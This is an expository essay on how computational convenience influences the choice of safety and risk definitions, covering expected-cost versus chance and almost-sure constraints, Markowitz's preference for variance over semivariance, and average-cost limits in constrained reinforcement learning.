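# How ease of optimization shapes which definitions of safety are adopted

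## What it means for one definition of safety to be weaker than another

Before engineers can train or design a system to be safe, they have to define safety mathematically. The same goal, such as a robot not hurting the people around it, can be defined in many ways, some of which need far less computation than others. Investors, control engineers and machine learning researchers have all had to choose among such definitions. The intended notion is the safety property people say they want, before anyone changes it for convenience. A formalism is a mathematical statement of that property that an algorithm can work on. It is tractable if standard methods can solve it, or at least make progress on it, with a practical amount of computation. Tractable formalisms may also be the laxer ones. Checking this requires a precise definition of "weaker" and a way to tell whether ease of optimization drove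 the choice of formalism.

### One robot, four requirements

Take a warehouse robot that carries boxes through aisles where people walk. After each run the operator adds up the harm as a single number, the cost of the run: a scrape on a shelf counts a few points, a bruised ankle 20, a serious injury 5,000. The robot follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. People move unpredictably, so one policy produces different costs on different runs. Here are four requirements the operator might impose:

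- The average cost over all runs is at most 10 points (an expected-cost constraint; "expectation" is the mathematical word for an average weighted by probability).
- The cost exceeds 10 points in at most 1% of runs (a chance constraint).
- The average cost in the worst 1% of runs is at most 10 points (a limit on conditional value at risk, or CVaR).
- No run costs more than 10 points (an almost-sure constraint, one that holds with probability one).

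All of them sound like "keep harm below 10". An optimizer copes with them very differently.

Most training uses gradient descent. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number in the policy, and each slope gives the change in cost when that number goes up a little. The algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to lower the cost, then repeats. This works best on convex functions, which are bowl-shaped, so any low point where the algorithm settles is the lowest. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it.

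Averages suit this procedure well. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016), in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, point out that the gradient on one randomly drawn training example is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average, so an algorithm can learn from a few examples at a time. The gradient of the maximum, however, depends on the single worst example, which a random draw will usually miss. Averages also suit policies that act over many steps, because the expected cost is linear in how often the policy takes each action in each situation. If the designer knows how the environment responds to actions, the problem becomes a linear program, which is routine to solve. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, call the expected-cost constraint "mathematically convenient" for this reason.

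Yes-or-no conditions are hard to optimize for a different reason. A small change in the robot's speed usually doesn't affect whether a run goes above 10 points, but at some point the answer flips. The slope is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent has no direction to move in. The same problem arises when a program sorts documents into two classes and the designer measures its error by counting mistakes. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) describes optimizing such a rule directly as impractical at scale, because the jump turns the task into a combinatorial search.

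A chance constraint in effect limits a quantile, the level that losses exceed with at most a stated small probability (called value at risk, or VaR, in finance). Quantiles can break convexity even when everything else in the problem is convex. Suppose another robot carries a fire extinguisher along a twenty-meter aisle and must be within two meters of the next fire at least half the time. Fires start at either end with equal probability. Waiting at either end satisfies the requirement, but waiting halfway between them does not. An algorithm that moves in small steps therefore cannot get from one acceptable region to the other without passing through positions that violate the requirement. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, list kinds of randomness for which the allowed region stays convex. But processing a chance constraint efficiently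 also requires being able to compute the probability, and they call that combination a "rare commodity".

Maxima are less awkward in this respect, since the maximum of several convex functions is still convex. The hard part is finding the worst case and learning from it. In *Online Learning with Composite Loss Functions*, Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2014) proved that learners that get feedback only on their own choices do worse when the loss is a maximum of recent values than when it is a linear combination of them. They measured regret, which is roughly the learner's total loss beyond that of a good fixed strategy in hindsight. Over T rounds, regret grows like the square root of T for a linear combination and at least like T to the power 2/3 for a maximum. Over a million rounds, that is about 1,000 against 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

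### Comparing feasible sets

The feasible set $F_A$ of a requirement A is the set of policies that satisfy it. A is weaker than another requirement B if every policy that satisfies B also satisfies A, but not the reverse ($F_B \subsetneq F_A$). The comparison has to cover whole policies because forbidding a list of dangerous states or actions doesn't always separate safe policies from unsafe ones. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) gives an example in which a safe policy and an unsafe one both use the same action in the same state, but differ in how often they do so.

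Four policies for the warehouse robot are enough to distinguish the requirements. The last column adds a version of the average limit a hundred times tighter.

| Cost per run under the policy | Average at most 10 | Above 10 in at most 1% of runs | Average of worst 1% at most 10 | Never above 10 | Average at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points in every run | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
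| 20 points in a fifth of runs, otherwise 0 | yes | no | no | no | no |
| 5,000 points in 1% of runs, otherwise 0 | no | yes | no | no | no |
| 50 points in 0.1% of runs, otherwise 0 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

With every limit set at 10, "never above 10" is the strictest definition. Any policy that satisfies it also satisfies the other three, but the bottom row shows that the reverse is not true. The CVaR limit is the next strictest, because a policy that meets it also meets the chance constraint and the average limit. If more than 1% of runs cost over 10 points, then the worst 1% all do, so their average is over 10 and the policy fails the CVaR limit. A policy that meets the CVaR limit also meets the average limit because the average over the worst runs is at least as high as the average over all runs. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) relies on this last fact to make its safety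 signal stronger than one based on average cost.

The average limit and the chance constraint each allow policies that the other rules out, so neither is weaker. The policy that bruises someone in a fifth of its runs passes the average limit but fails the chance constraint, while the policy that seriously injures someone in 1% of its runs fails the average limit but passes the chance constraint. *SteinGate* (2026) objects to average limits because a policy can balance rare catastrophes against many safe runs. This is correct, since a policy that causes one serious injury in a thousand runs averages 5 points and passes the average limit. But that policy also passes the chance constraint, which depends only on how many runs are bad, not on how bad they are.

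If the average limit is lowered to 0.1, the worst 1% of runs can average at most 0.1 / 0.01 = 10, even if all the harm falls in them. The average limit then implies both the CVaR limit and the chance constraint, and is stricter than either, as the top row shows. It is now incomparable with "never above 10", meaning that neither implies the other. Whether an average limit is weaker than a chance constraint therefore depends on the thresholds.

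Robotics researchers sometimes enforce a stronger definition of safety to guarantee a weaker one. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on humanoid and aerial robots, starts from the requirement that a robot enter an unsafe state with probability at most δ over T + 1 steps. The method adds 1 − δ/(T + 1) for each step in an unsafe state, subtracts δ/(T + 1) for each step in a safe one, and keeps the average total at or below zero. If later steps are not discounted, this means the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ. The probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed that expected number, so the original requirement also holds. However, a robot can meet the original requirement without meeting the stronger one. If it spends ten steps in unsafe states in 1% of its runs and none in the rest, it meets a 1% probability limit, but its expected number of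 unsafe steps is 0.1, ten times the limit of 0.01.

The phrase "with high probability" can mislead in such comparisons. The safety theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy the algorithm selects satisfies an expected-cost constraint. This is not a chance constraint, because the probability covers luck during learning, and a single run can still go over the limit.

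### Relaxations, conservative approximations and surrogates

When engineers cannot optimize a formal definition of safety directly, they replace it with one they can optimize. The replacement is weaker than the original, and is called a relaxation, if it allows every policy the original allows and some that the original forbids. The optimizer may then return a policy that violates the original definition. For example, "average at most 10" is a relaxation of "never above 10".

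A replacement definition is a conservative approximation if its feasible set is contained in the original's. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) define the term this way in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, as Nemirovski and Shapiro had done for chance constraints. Any policy the optimizer returns is then safe by the original definition, though it may not be the best policy that definition allows. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) describes two ways to build a conservative approximation. The designer can limit a function that is never smaller than the probability of a violation, or require the design to withstand every disturbance in a set large enough to cover the stated probability. The CVaR limit is a conservative approximation of the chance constraint with the same threshold. In the third row of the table, its extra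 strictness rules out a policy that injures someone in one run out of a hundred, so the strictness need not be a defect.

Random sampling falls between these categories. In the scenario approach, the designer draws many random situations and requires the design to work in all of them. For a problem with 200 decision variables, Nemirovski and Shapiro quote a sample size of 285,063 for 99% confidence that the solution violates its constraints at most 1% of the time. Nemirovski (2012), in *On safe tractable approximations of chance constraints*, stresses that the scenario approach is not a conservative approximation. In some examples, the sampled problem admits designs that break the chance constraint, however many scenarios the designer draws. The guarantee covers only the optimal solution of the sampled problem, and only with high probability.

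A surrogate is a smooth or convex function that the algorithm optimizes in place of the quantity of interest. Some surrogates are guaranteed never to fall below that quantity. One is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − hy), which programmers often use when a score h classifies examples labeled y = +1 or −1. Whenever the score has the wrong sign, the hinge loss is at least 1, so the average hinge loss is never below the fraction of mistakes. An average of 0.03 on the training examples therefore means that the rule misclassifies at most 3% of them. *Supervised Classification* (2017) gives this upper bound as the idea behind convex surrogates. However, the surrogate loss can be high even when there are very few mistakes.

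Other surrogates don't guarantee safety at all. In *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, Kim (2026) criticizes the habit of calling a robot safe after adding a penalty for unsafe behavior to its objective. The penalty discourages collisions, but a large enough gain in another part of the objective can outweigh it. Kim calls such systems "safety-informed".

Even if a surrogate agrees well with its target on test cases, optimizing the surrogate may produce a policy that does poorly on the target, because optimization moves toward policies that nobody tested. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a condition that limits this loss. Suppose the surrogate and target values differ by at most ε for every available policy. Then the policy with the highest surrogate value falls short of the best policy's target value by at most 2ε. This is because the best policy's surrogate value is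 at most ε below its target value, the chosen policy's surrogate value is at least as high, and the chosen policy's target value is at most ε below its surrogate value. The bound is not guaranteed if the condition holds only for some of the available policies. Even when the bound holds, the target itself may omit something critical.

### Two gaps that are easy to confuse

That omission belongs to a different stage of the work. The modeling gap is the difference between the intended notion of safety and its first formal statement, and the optimization gap is the difference between that statement and what the algorithm actually optimizes. Suppose the warehouse operator wants nobody to get hurt, writes "cost above 10 points in at most 1% of runs", and then trains the robot on average cost. If the points leave out near misses that frighten people, that is a modeling gap, and even an optimizer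 of unlimited power would not close it. The switch from a probability to an average is an optimization gap, which better algorithms could remove.

An objective can differ from what its designer wants because nobody could define the intended goal, or because a substitute was easier to optimize. The literature on AI safety has mostly treated these two cases together. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) distinguish the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (the objective the designer builds in), and the resulting behavior. In their example, a robot should move a mug quickly without breaking anything, and its objective rewards keeping its distance from objects and penalizes slowness and misplacement. Distance might stand in for "without breaking anything" because nobody could define breakage, or because distance is smooth and breakage is a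 yes-or-no event. Their scheme would count both as the same departure from the ideal. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the term "specification gaming" for behavior that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome, which can also happen in either case.

Only the optimization gap allows proofs, because it is the only one where both sides have exact feasible sets. The modeling gap is more like a measurement problem. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) borrows from measurement theory the distinction between a construct, such as mathematical ability, and a procedure for measuring it, such as an exam. We can check whether the exam passes people who plainly lack the ability, but we have no formula for the ability to compare the exam with. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) avoids this problem in small artificial environments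 by specifying the intended behavior as a performance function hidden from the learning agent. Outside such environments, a claim that a formalism is weaker than the intended notion has to rest on cases where people agree about what is safe.

Convenience can also influence a definition of safety before anyone writes one down. An engineer who knows that averages are easy to optimize may write an average as the first formal statement, leaving no stricter formula on record to compare it with.

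### Telling whether convenience decided

Adopters' stated reasons are the most direct evidence of why they chose a definition. Nemirovski and Shapiro say they replace the chance constraint because it may be computationally intractable. Lu and Yi's remark about convenience is weaker evidence of motive, because they are proposing an alternative to the formalism they describe. The reasons are often mixed. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler give three for the popularity of average loss over maximal loss, and only the first is about optimization. Average loss is easy to minimize a few examples at a time; pushing the training loss lower may not help on new data; and a single mislabeled example can ruin the maximum.

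Hardness results for the alternative are a second kind of evidence. Nemirovski cites a theorem of Khachiyan about random disturbances that are independent and uniformly distributed over an interval, one of the simplest kinds of randomness. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe, no algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of digits of accuracy can compute the probability that a linear constraint holds under such disturbances. The theorem shows that the alternative is hard to compute in general, but not that anyone avoided it for that reason. The same chance constraint is tractable in some special cases, such as when the disturbances are normally distributed.

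The strongest evidence that convenience shapes the choice of definition would be a change of definition soon after a better algorithm appeared, because convenience would have changed while the intended notion presumably had not. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler provide a suitable algorithm, which treats training as a game in which one player picks examples that the model gets wrong and the other improves the model. The extra work per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples. If people use average loss only because it is convenient, efficient methods like this should lead them to switch. If they don't switch, noisy labels and performance on new data become the better explanation.

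One of three rival explanations to rule out is ease of estimation, the number of runs it takes to learn whether a policy meets the requirement. This number grows as the permitted violations become rarer. To be 95% confident that violations occur in at most 1% of runs, one needs about 300 runs without a violation; for one run in 100,000, one needs about 300,000. Estimation is a separate difficulty from optimization, and a formalism can be easy to estimate but hard to optimize. Lu and Yi separate the two difficulties. They give a method for learning under chance constraints and prove that the number of samples it needs is the smallest possible up to logarithmic factors. The part of that number that comes from learning the reward grows just as it does without a chance constraint. Their proof assumes a planner that can solve the constrained problem, but they do not claim that such a planner would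 be fast.

Someone who has to demonstrate compliance might also prefer an average or a small probability because it is easier to audit, even if they had a perfect optimizer. A regulator with the robot's logs can estimate the average cost and count the runs above the limit. But the regulator can't confirm that the robot will never exceed the limit, however many good runs are in the logs, though one bad run would refute it. Kim gives the example of a system that succeeds a million times and fails on the next attempt.

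A stricter definition of safety can also reduce performance. Wachi and colleagues note that almost-sure constraints usually lower the reward a policy can earn, and Nemirovski and Shapiro present the chance constraint as a compromise for cases where "always" would be too costly or impossible. Kim gives the example of a vehicle that must not hit a wall. If its top braking rate is u and its speed toward the wall is v, it needs a distance of at least v²/(2u) to stop. At 10 meters per second, with a braking rate of 5 meters per second squared, it must start to brake at least 10 meters away. The vehicle can be sure of never hitting the wall only if it keeps that distance or drives more slowly. An operator who accepts a small chance of collision in exchange for speed has chosen a weaker requirement, and would do so even if the stricter one took no effort to compute.

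## Variance as the measure of investment risk

Harry Markowitz, the economist whose 1952 article and 1959 book founded modern portfolio theory, is a rare case of someone who adopted a convenient definition and explained why in print. He wanted to know how an investor should divide money among assets to earn a good return without too much risk, so he needed a number for risk. He chose the variance of returns, the average squared distance between each period's return and the mean. Its square root is the standard deviation, which investors call volatility. He also considered semivariance, which counts only the periods when the return falls short of a benchmark B, such as zero. For returns $R_1, \dots, R_T$ with mean $\mu$, the two are:

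$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(R_t-\mu)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{semivariance} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min(R_t-B,\,0)^2$$

Two invented assets show how far apart these can be. Variance and semivariance are in squared percentage points, and the benchmark is zero.

| | Asset L | Asset G |
|---|---|---|
| Return in nine years out of ten | +5% | −1% |
| Return in the tenth year | −25% | +29% |
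| Mean return | 2% | 2% |
| Variance | 81 | 81 |
| Semivariance | 62.5 | 0.9 |

L and G are equally risky by variance, but L is about 70 times as risky by semivariance, because it occasionally loses a quarter of the investor's money, while G's only large surprise is a gain. Real shares can behave like G. *Volatility* (Estrada, 2026) gives the example of the software company Oracle, whose shares had an annual volatility of 91.7% from 1995 to 2004, mostly because they returned 289.8% in 1999.

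### Markowitz's reasons

Markowitz gave semivariance a whole chapter of his 1959 book. *Avoiding the Downside* (Markowitz, Starer and colleagues, 2019) quotes the passage where he compares it with variance on "cost, convenience, familiarity, and the desirability of the portfolios produced by the analysis". He favored semivariance on the last of these, saying it tends "to produce better portfolios". Variance had the advantage on the other three, according to *Mean-Semivariance Optimization* (Estrada, 2007). By his 1990 Nobel lecture, Markowitz was calling semivariance the more plausible measure of risk.

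On the computers of the 1950s, an analysis based on semivariance took two to four times as long as one based on variance. Variance was also more convenient, which Estrada explains by the inputs each measure requires. To compute the variance of any mix of 100 assets, an analyst needs their 100 variances and 4,950 covariances, which measure how each pair of assets moves together. Semivariance requires the entire joint distribution of returns, meaning the probability of every combination of outcomes. Variance was more familiar too, but Markowitz expected that advantage to fade because people could also get used to semivariance.

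Markowitz, who made variance the standard measure, said at the time that he thought semivariance gave better portfolios. This is strong evidence that he chose variance for convenience in a broad sense. It is weaker evidence that he chose it for ease of optimization in particular, because only the first of his three reasons is purely about computation.

### A matrix that changes with the portfolio

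If $x_i$ is the share of the money in asset i and $\sigma_{ij}$ is the covariance of assets i and j (or the variance of asset i, when i and j are the same), the variance of the portfolio is

$$\sum_i \sum_j x_i\, x_j\, \sigma_{ij}.$$

The covariances don't depend on the shares, so the analyst calculates them once. The portfolio's variance is then a bowl-shaped quadratic function of the shares. In the simplest versions of the problem, setting its slopes to zero gives a set of linear equations, and their solution is a formula for the best portfolio.

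We can write semivariance in the same form, but then the matrix of coefficients depends on the portfolio. Estrada illustrates this with the American S&P 500 and Japanese Nikkei 225 share indexes from 1997 to 2006. In 1997 the S&P rose 31.0% and the Nikkei fell 21.2%. A portfolio with 80% in the S&P gained 20.6% that year, so 1997 adds nothing to its semivariance. A portfolio with only 10% in the S&P lost 16.0%, so 1997 does add to its semivariance. Over the decade, the S&P's own entry in the matrix is 0.0082 for the first portfolio and 0.0249 for the second. The analyst therefore has to know the portfolio's weights before calculating the matrix that is used to find them.

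Estrada's remedy was to check whether each asset fell short of the benchmark, instead of whether the portfolio did. This gives one fixed matrix for all portfolios, so the usual formulas apply. It also ignores how a gain on one asset can offset a loss on another, which makes it a conservative approximation that never understates the semivariance of a portfolio without short positions (bets that an asset will fall). Across 100 random portfolios of the 30 stocks in the Dow Jones index, the average semideviation (the square root of semivariance) was 12.90% a year by this method, compared with a true figure of 10.23%.

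When the analyst works from a record of past returns, gradient descent can minimize semivariance, because it is then a convex function of the shares. The portfolio's return in each period is linear in the shares, and the squared shortfall is a convex function of that return, with a slope that never jumps. But the minimum has no closed formula, and the changing matrix has given semivariance a reputation for being intractable. Ferrari, Paterlini and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothed semicovariance estimation for portfolio selection*, still describe minimizing it as "analytically intractable and numerically challenging".

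Markowitz had published an efficient method in the 1959 book. The matrix changes only when a period switches between falling short of the benchmark and meeting it, so between switches the task is an ordinary variance problem. The algorithm starts with the portfolio that has the highest expected return and gradually puts more weight on avoiding risk. The best portfolio moves in a straight line until a period switches or an asset reaches its maximum or minimum share. The algorithm then updates the problem and continues.

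In the early 1990s Markowitz and three co-authors rewrote the problem of minimizing shortfalls so that standard software for minimizing variance could solve it. They split the portfolio's result in each period into a surplus $p_t$ and a shortfall $n_t$, neither of which can be negative, and minimized the sum of the squared shortfalls under linear constraints. This adds two variables for every period, or 240 for ten years of monthly returns, which they considered manageable on an ordinary desktop computer.

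### Why variance outlasted its computing advantage

Markowitz and colleagues found in 2019 that variance still dominated asset management and that investors had largely forgotten semivariance, even though computing costs had fallen. Estrada wrote in 2026 that the 1959 reasons of cost and convenience for using variance "hardly apply nowadays". Ease of optimization therefore explains the adoption of variance better than its persistence. However, some investors may still avoid semivariance because they wrongly believe it is intractable.

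Ease of estimation better explains why variance has survived as a measure of risk. In *Mean-Variance Optimization Is a Good Choice*, Rigamonti (2020) tested whether investors who care only about the downside would do better by minimizing semivariance rather than variance. The test measured the risk that matters to these investors, downside deviation (also called semideviation), on returns that were not used to choose the portfolio.

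Rigamonti first tested one stock at a time, simulating 500,000 returns for each of four stocks by drawing at random from their monthly returns between 1973 and 2016. The test compared a direct estimate of semivariance around the mean with half the estimated variance, which is correct only if returns are symmetric. For a stock with a skewness of −0.44, a moderate lean toward large losses, the direct estimate became more accurate only with about 800 months (67 years) of data. For a stock with a similar lean toward large gains, it took 300 months. For a stock with a very strong lean toward gains (skewness 2.79), the direct estimate was always more accurate.

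The second test used four pairs of stocks, and each portfolio was chosen using between 10 and 70 years of simulated monthly data. When the only aim was to minimize risk, minimizing variance nearly always gave a lower downside deviation than minimizing semivariance. Minimizing semivariance gave the lower figure for only one pair, whose returns were skewed toward gains, and only with more than 40 years of data. Minimizing semivariance did somewhat better when the portfolio also had to reach a target return.

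The last test used real weekly returns on 28 Dow Jones stocks from 1990 to 2016. Rigamonti chose portfolios from the previous five or ten years of data and followed them over 843 weeks. With either period, minimizing variance gave the lowest downside deviation.

Semivariance did poorly because a direct estimate uses only the returns below the benchmark, whereas variance uses all of them. In a further simulation, about half of the returns fell below the benchmark when the assets were skewed toward gains, but only 40% to 43% did when they were skewed toward losses. Semivariance therefore has the least data for assets like L, where variance is most misleading. Variance also benefits from shrinkage, a standard technique that reduces error by pulling a noisy covariance matrix toward a simpler one. Rigamonti knew of no equivalent for semivariance.

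The Dow Jones comparison was not quite even, because the variance portfolios had the benefit of shrinkage while the semivariance portfolios relied on Estrada's approximation. Rigamonti used the approximation in the belief that an exact solution was infeasible for more than a few assets, but Markowitz's method could have handled 28. Some of variance's advantage may therefore come from poor optimization of semivariance. The tests on pairs avoid this problem because a fine grid search found the minimum-semivariance portfolio for each sample, and that portfolio still usually did worse than the variance one. In the Dow Jones test, variance also beat CVaR, which needs no such approximation. The estimation problem is therefore real, but its size for large portfolios is less certain.

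So even an investor with unlimited computing power would have a good reason to minimize variance if they had only ten years of data. Because variance is easier both to optimize and to estimate, we can't infer from its popularity which advantage led investors to adopt it. Markowitz's words are good evidence of why he chose variance in 1959, but not of why millions of later investors did. Many of them may have used it simply because everyone else did.

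Investors may also have found that variance was rarely misleading. For stock indexes of 47 countries and 65 industries, Estrada compared the ranking by volatility with rankings by seven measures of downside risk. The correlation with the ranking by semideviation was between 0.96 and 0.98, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For the worst monthly loss it was between 0.62 and 0.81, and for the share of months with a loss it was as low as 0.29. The close match with semideviation suggests that volatility is an adequate substitute for it when choosing among broad indexes. The match may not hold for single stocks or options, whose returns can be much more lopsided.

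### Neither weaker nor stricter

Variance penalizes gains as well as losses, so it is not simply a weaker definition of risk than semivariance. Suppose one fund caps variance at 100 and another caps semivariance, measured below the mean, at 50. For symmetric returns the two caps are equivalent, because half of the variance comes from below the mean. But Asset L passes the variance cap with 81 and fails the semivariance cap with 72.9. An asset that returns −2.5% in nine years out of ten and 42.5% in the tenth fails the variance cap with 182 and passes the semivariance cap with 18.

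A cap on variance is stricter than the same cap on semivariance as long as the benchmark is no higher than the mean return. Semivariance then can't exceed variance, so keeping variance under 50 also keeps semivariance under 50. Investors who care only about losses can therefore use variance as a conservative approximation, though they will reject some assets whose unexpected returns are mostly gains. The guarantee fails if the benchmark is above the mean. For example, an asset that loses exactly 5% every year has zero variance but positive semivariance when the benchmark is zero.

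Whether penalizing gains is a mistake depends on the intended notion of risk. Markowitz believed that investors should maximize expected utility, the average value to them of their final wealth, and he judged measures of risk by how well they served that goal. In *Markowitz Revisited* (1976), he conceded that if variance did not serve it, the method "merely gives us the wrong answer at low cost". He defended variance in Morningstar Advisor (2010) by saying that a quadratic function, whose expected value depends only on the mean and the variance, comes very close to logarithmic utility, a common choice for long-term investors, for returns between a loss of 30% or 40% and a gain of 40% or 50%.

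One such quadratic is r − r²/2, where r is the return. For a gain of 40% it is 0.32, while the logarithm of the investor's growth in wealth, ln(1 + r), is 0.34. Both are below 0.40 because extra money is worth less to someone who already has more, so this investor wants some discount on large gains. For a loss of 30% the two figures are −0.345 and −0.357, but for a loss of 80% they are −1.12 and −1.61, so the quadratic badly understates the harm of the larger loss. Semivariance also squares shortfalls, so switching to it would not by itself correct that error.

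## Limits on average cost in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) tries actions, collects rewards and adjusts its policy to earn more. The standard definition of safety here is a limit on the average harm the agent does. Engineers who train robots this way use that limit more often than variance, the measure of risk that investors adopted.

The formal model is the constrained Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, apart from chance. In each episode, or run, the agent passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_H$. At step h it takes an action $a_h$, earns a reward $r(s_h,a_h)$ and incurs a cost $c(s_h,a_h)$, which is usually zero or positive. The designer sets a budget $\xi$ and looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

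$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=0}^{H} r(s_h,a_h)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=0}^{H} c(s_h,a_h)\Big]\le \xi .$$

The agent must maximize its average total reward while keeping its average total cost within the budget. Many versions also discount later steps by multiplying the reward and cost at step $h$ by $\gamma^h$, for some $\gamma$ slightly below 1.

### Why an average is convenient

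Cost has the same form here as reward, since both are sums over steps, averaged over episodes. Most reinforcement learning algorithms estimate a value function, which gives the average reward the agent will collect from a given state onward. They use the fact that the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the average value of the next state. Average cost obeys the same rule, so the same code can estimate it. The two value functions also add up. If reward and cost have the same discount, then for any number λ

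$$V_{r+\lambda c} = V_r + \lambda V_c .$$

If the cost is added to the reward with a negative weight λ, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximize the sum. Lagrangian methods adjust λ during training until the policy's average cost is within the limit. Wachi and colleagues say that the expected-cost form is popular partly because of its "high affinity with the value function". They directly credit convenience, but they were surveying the field and were not the people who first adopted the form.

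A problem small enough for an algorithm to list every state becomes the linear program mentioned earlier. The unknowns are the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state, and the agent must leave each state as often as it enters it.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut through a busy aisle, with reward 10 and cost 4, or a detour, with reward 6 and cost 0. Its budget is an average cost of 1 per episode. If it takes the shortcut in a fraction x of episodes, its average reward is 6 + 4x and its average cost is 4x. The best choice is x = 1/4, so the robot takes the shortcut at random in a quarter of its episodes, for an average reward of 7. Without randomizing, it would have to take the detour every time, for a reward of 6. Under the best policy, three quarters of episodes cost nothing and the rest cost four times the budget.

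### What an average budget permits

Two policies each have a cost budget of 1 per episode. Policy A has a cost of 1 in every episode. Policy B has a cost of 0 in 99 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other. Both average 1 and so meet the average limit, but only A meets the budget almost surely. If B earns even slightly more reward, the optimizer will select B.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that average cost treats policies like A and B alike and ignores how unsafe steps cluster. In their illustration, two paths through a forbidden zone have similar total costs, but one includes eight unsafe steps in a row and the other at most three. They consider the longer violation more harmful and propose measuring the longest run of unsafe steps.

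Minimizing average cost can favor a policy that fails more often. Roche, Watanabe and Chanel give an example in *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*. A safe policy always reaches its goal, at a cost of 20. A risky policy reaches it only 40% of the time, at a cost of 25. The other 60% of the time, it fails early after spending 5 and incurs a penalty of 10. Its average cost is 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 15 = 19, so minimizing average cost selects the risky policy, even though it is less reliable and costs more when it succeeds. Similarly, a firefighting drone that crashes after ten seconds uses little fuel but puts out no fire. Requiring a minimum success rate limits this effect but doesn't remove it, because the objective still rewards low-cost failures.

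### Seven ways to write the constraint

Wachi and colleagues compare seven common formulations. Their survey includes a table of representative methods, which has the following number of entries for each.

| Formulation | What must hold | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | The average total cost of an episode is within the budget | 22 |
| Expected time in unsafe states | The average number of unsafe steps, usually discounted, is within a limit | 4 |
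| Joint chance constraint | The probability of any unsafe step during the episode is within a limit | 4 |
| Expected cost per step | The average cost at each step is within that step's limit | 4 |
| Almost-sure total cost | The total cost of every episode is within the budget | 2 |
| Almost-sure cost per step, fixed limit | No step ever costs more than the limit | 8 |
| Almost-sure cost per step, changing limit | No step ever costs more than that step's limit | 2 |

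Expected total cost accounts for 22 of the 46 entries, and 30 of the 46 limit an average of some kind. These counts don't measure how widely each approach is used, because the surveyors selected the methods and one work appears under two headings.

Some of the formulations are special cases of others. Expected time in unsafe states is an expected total cost in which each unsafe step costs 1 and each safe step costs 0. A fixed limit per step is a special case of a changing limit, with the same value at every step. Limiting the undiscounted expected number of unsafe steps is a conservative approximation of the joint chance constraint.

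Wachi and colleagues also argue that a limit on total cost can always be converted into limits on single steps, where each step's limit is the remaining budget. This works only if the limits can depend on the cost already incurred, so the agent has to keep track of that cost. Suppose an episode has two steps and a total budget of 1. The agent may incur a cost of 1 at the first step and 0 at the second, or the reverse. Fixed limits that allow both would have to be at least 1 at each step, so they would also allow a total cost of 2.

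The software libraries may reinforce the popularity of expected total cost. The five shared libraries named in the table (Safety Starter Agents, FSRL, OSRL, SafePO and OmniSafe) together implement 13 of the 22 expected-cost entries and both of the almost-sure total-cost entries, but none of the methods for the other five formulations. Wachi and colleagues say that using one of these libraries is the easiest way to start. A newcomer who does so will probably limit average cost, whether or not that definition of safety suits the task.

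But the expected-cost form has not made safety easy to prove. In the table, only six of the 17 expected-cost entries for methods that learn by interacting with their environment have a guarantee that the final policy is safe, and only one of those six also has a guarantee during training. All eight entries with a fixed almost-sure limit per step have a guarantee for the final policy, and seven also have one during training. Wachi and colleagues consider limits on single steps easier to handle than limits on totals, both in theory and in practice. Average total cost is convenient mainly because it fits well with algorithms that people already had.

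### Limits that hold at every moment

A car with a 50-liter tank cannot burn 60 liters of fuel before refueling, even if its net consumption for the whole trip is under 50. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) studies limits of this kind, called anytime constraints, which require the agent's running total cost to stay within the budget at every step with probability one. If costs are never negative, this is the same as an almost-sure limit on the final total, because the running total never decreases.

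They proved that finding the best policy under such a limit is NP-hard, which means that no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. The proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold. The agent faces one item at each step and either takes it or leaves it. The item's value is the reward, its weight is the cost, and the bag's capacity is the budget, so the best policy gives the best set of items. Randomizing does not help, because every randomized policy has a deterministic counterpart that never costs more and earns at least as much.

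An average limit makes the same problem easy. Suppose the bag holds 10 kilograms and there are three items:

| Item | Weight | Value | Value per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 9 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |

If the bag must never be overweight, the best choice is items 2 and 3, worth 13. In general, finding the best set can require searching through a huge number of combinations. If the bag only has to be within its limit on average, the agent can take items in order of value per kilogram until the average weight reaches the limit. Here it always takes item 1 and takes item 2 with probability 0.8. The average weight is 6 + 0.8 × 5 = 10 and the average value is 9 + 0.8 × 7 = 14.6. But in 80% of episodes the bag weighs 11 kilograms, which is over the 10-kilogram limit.

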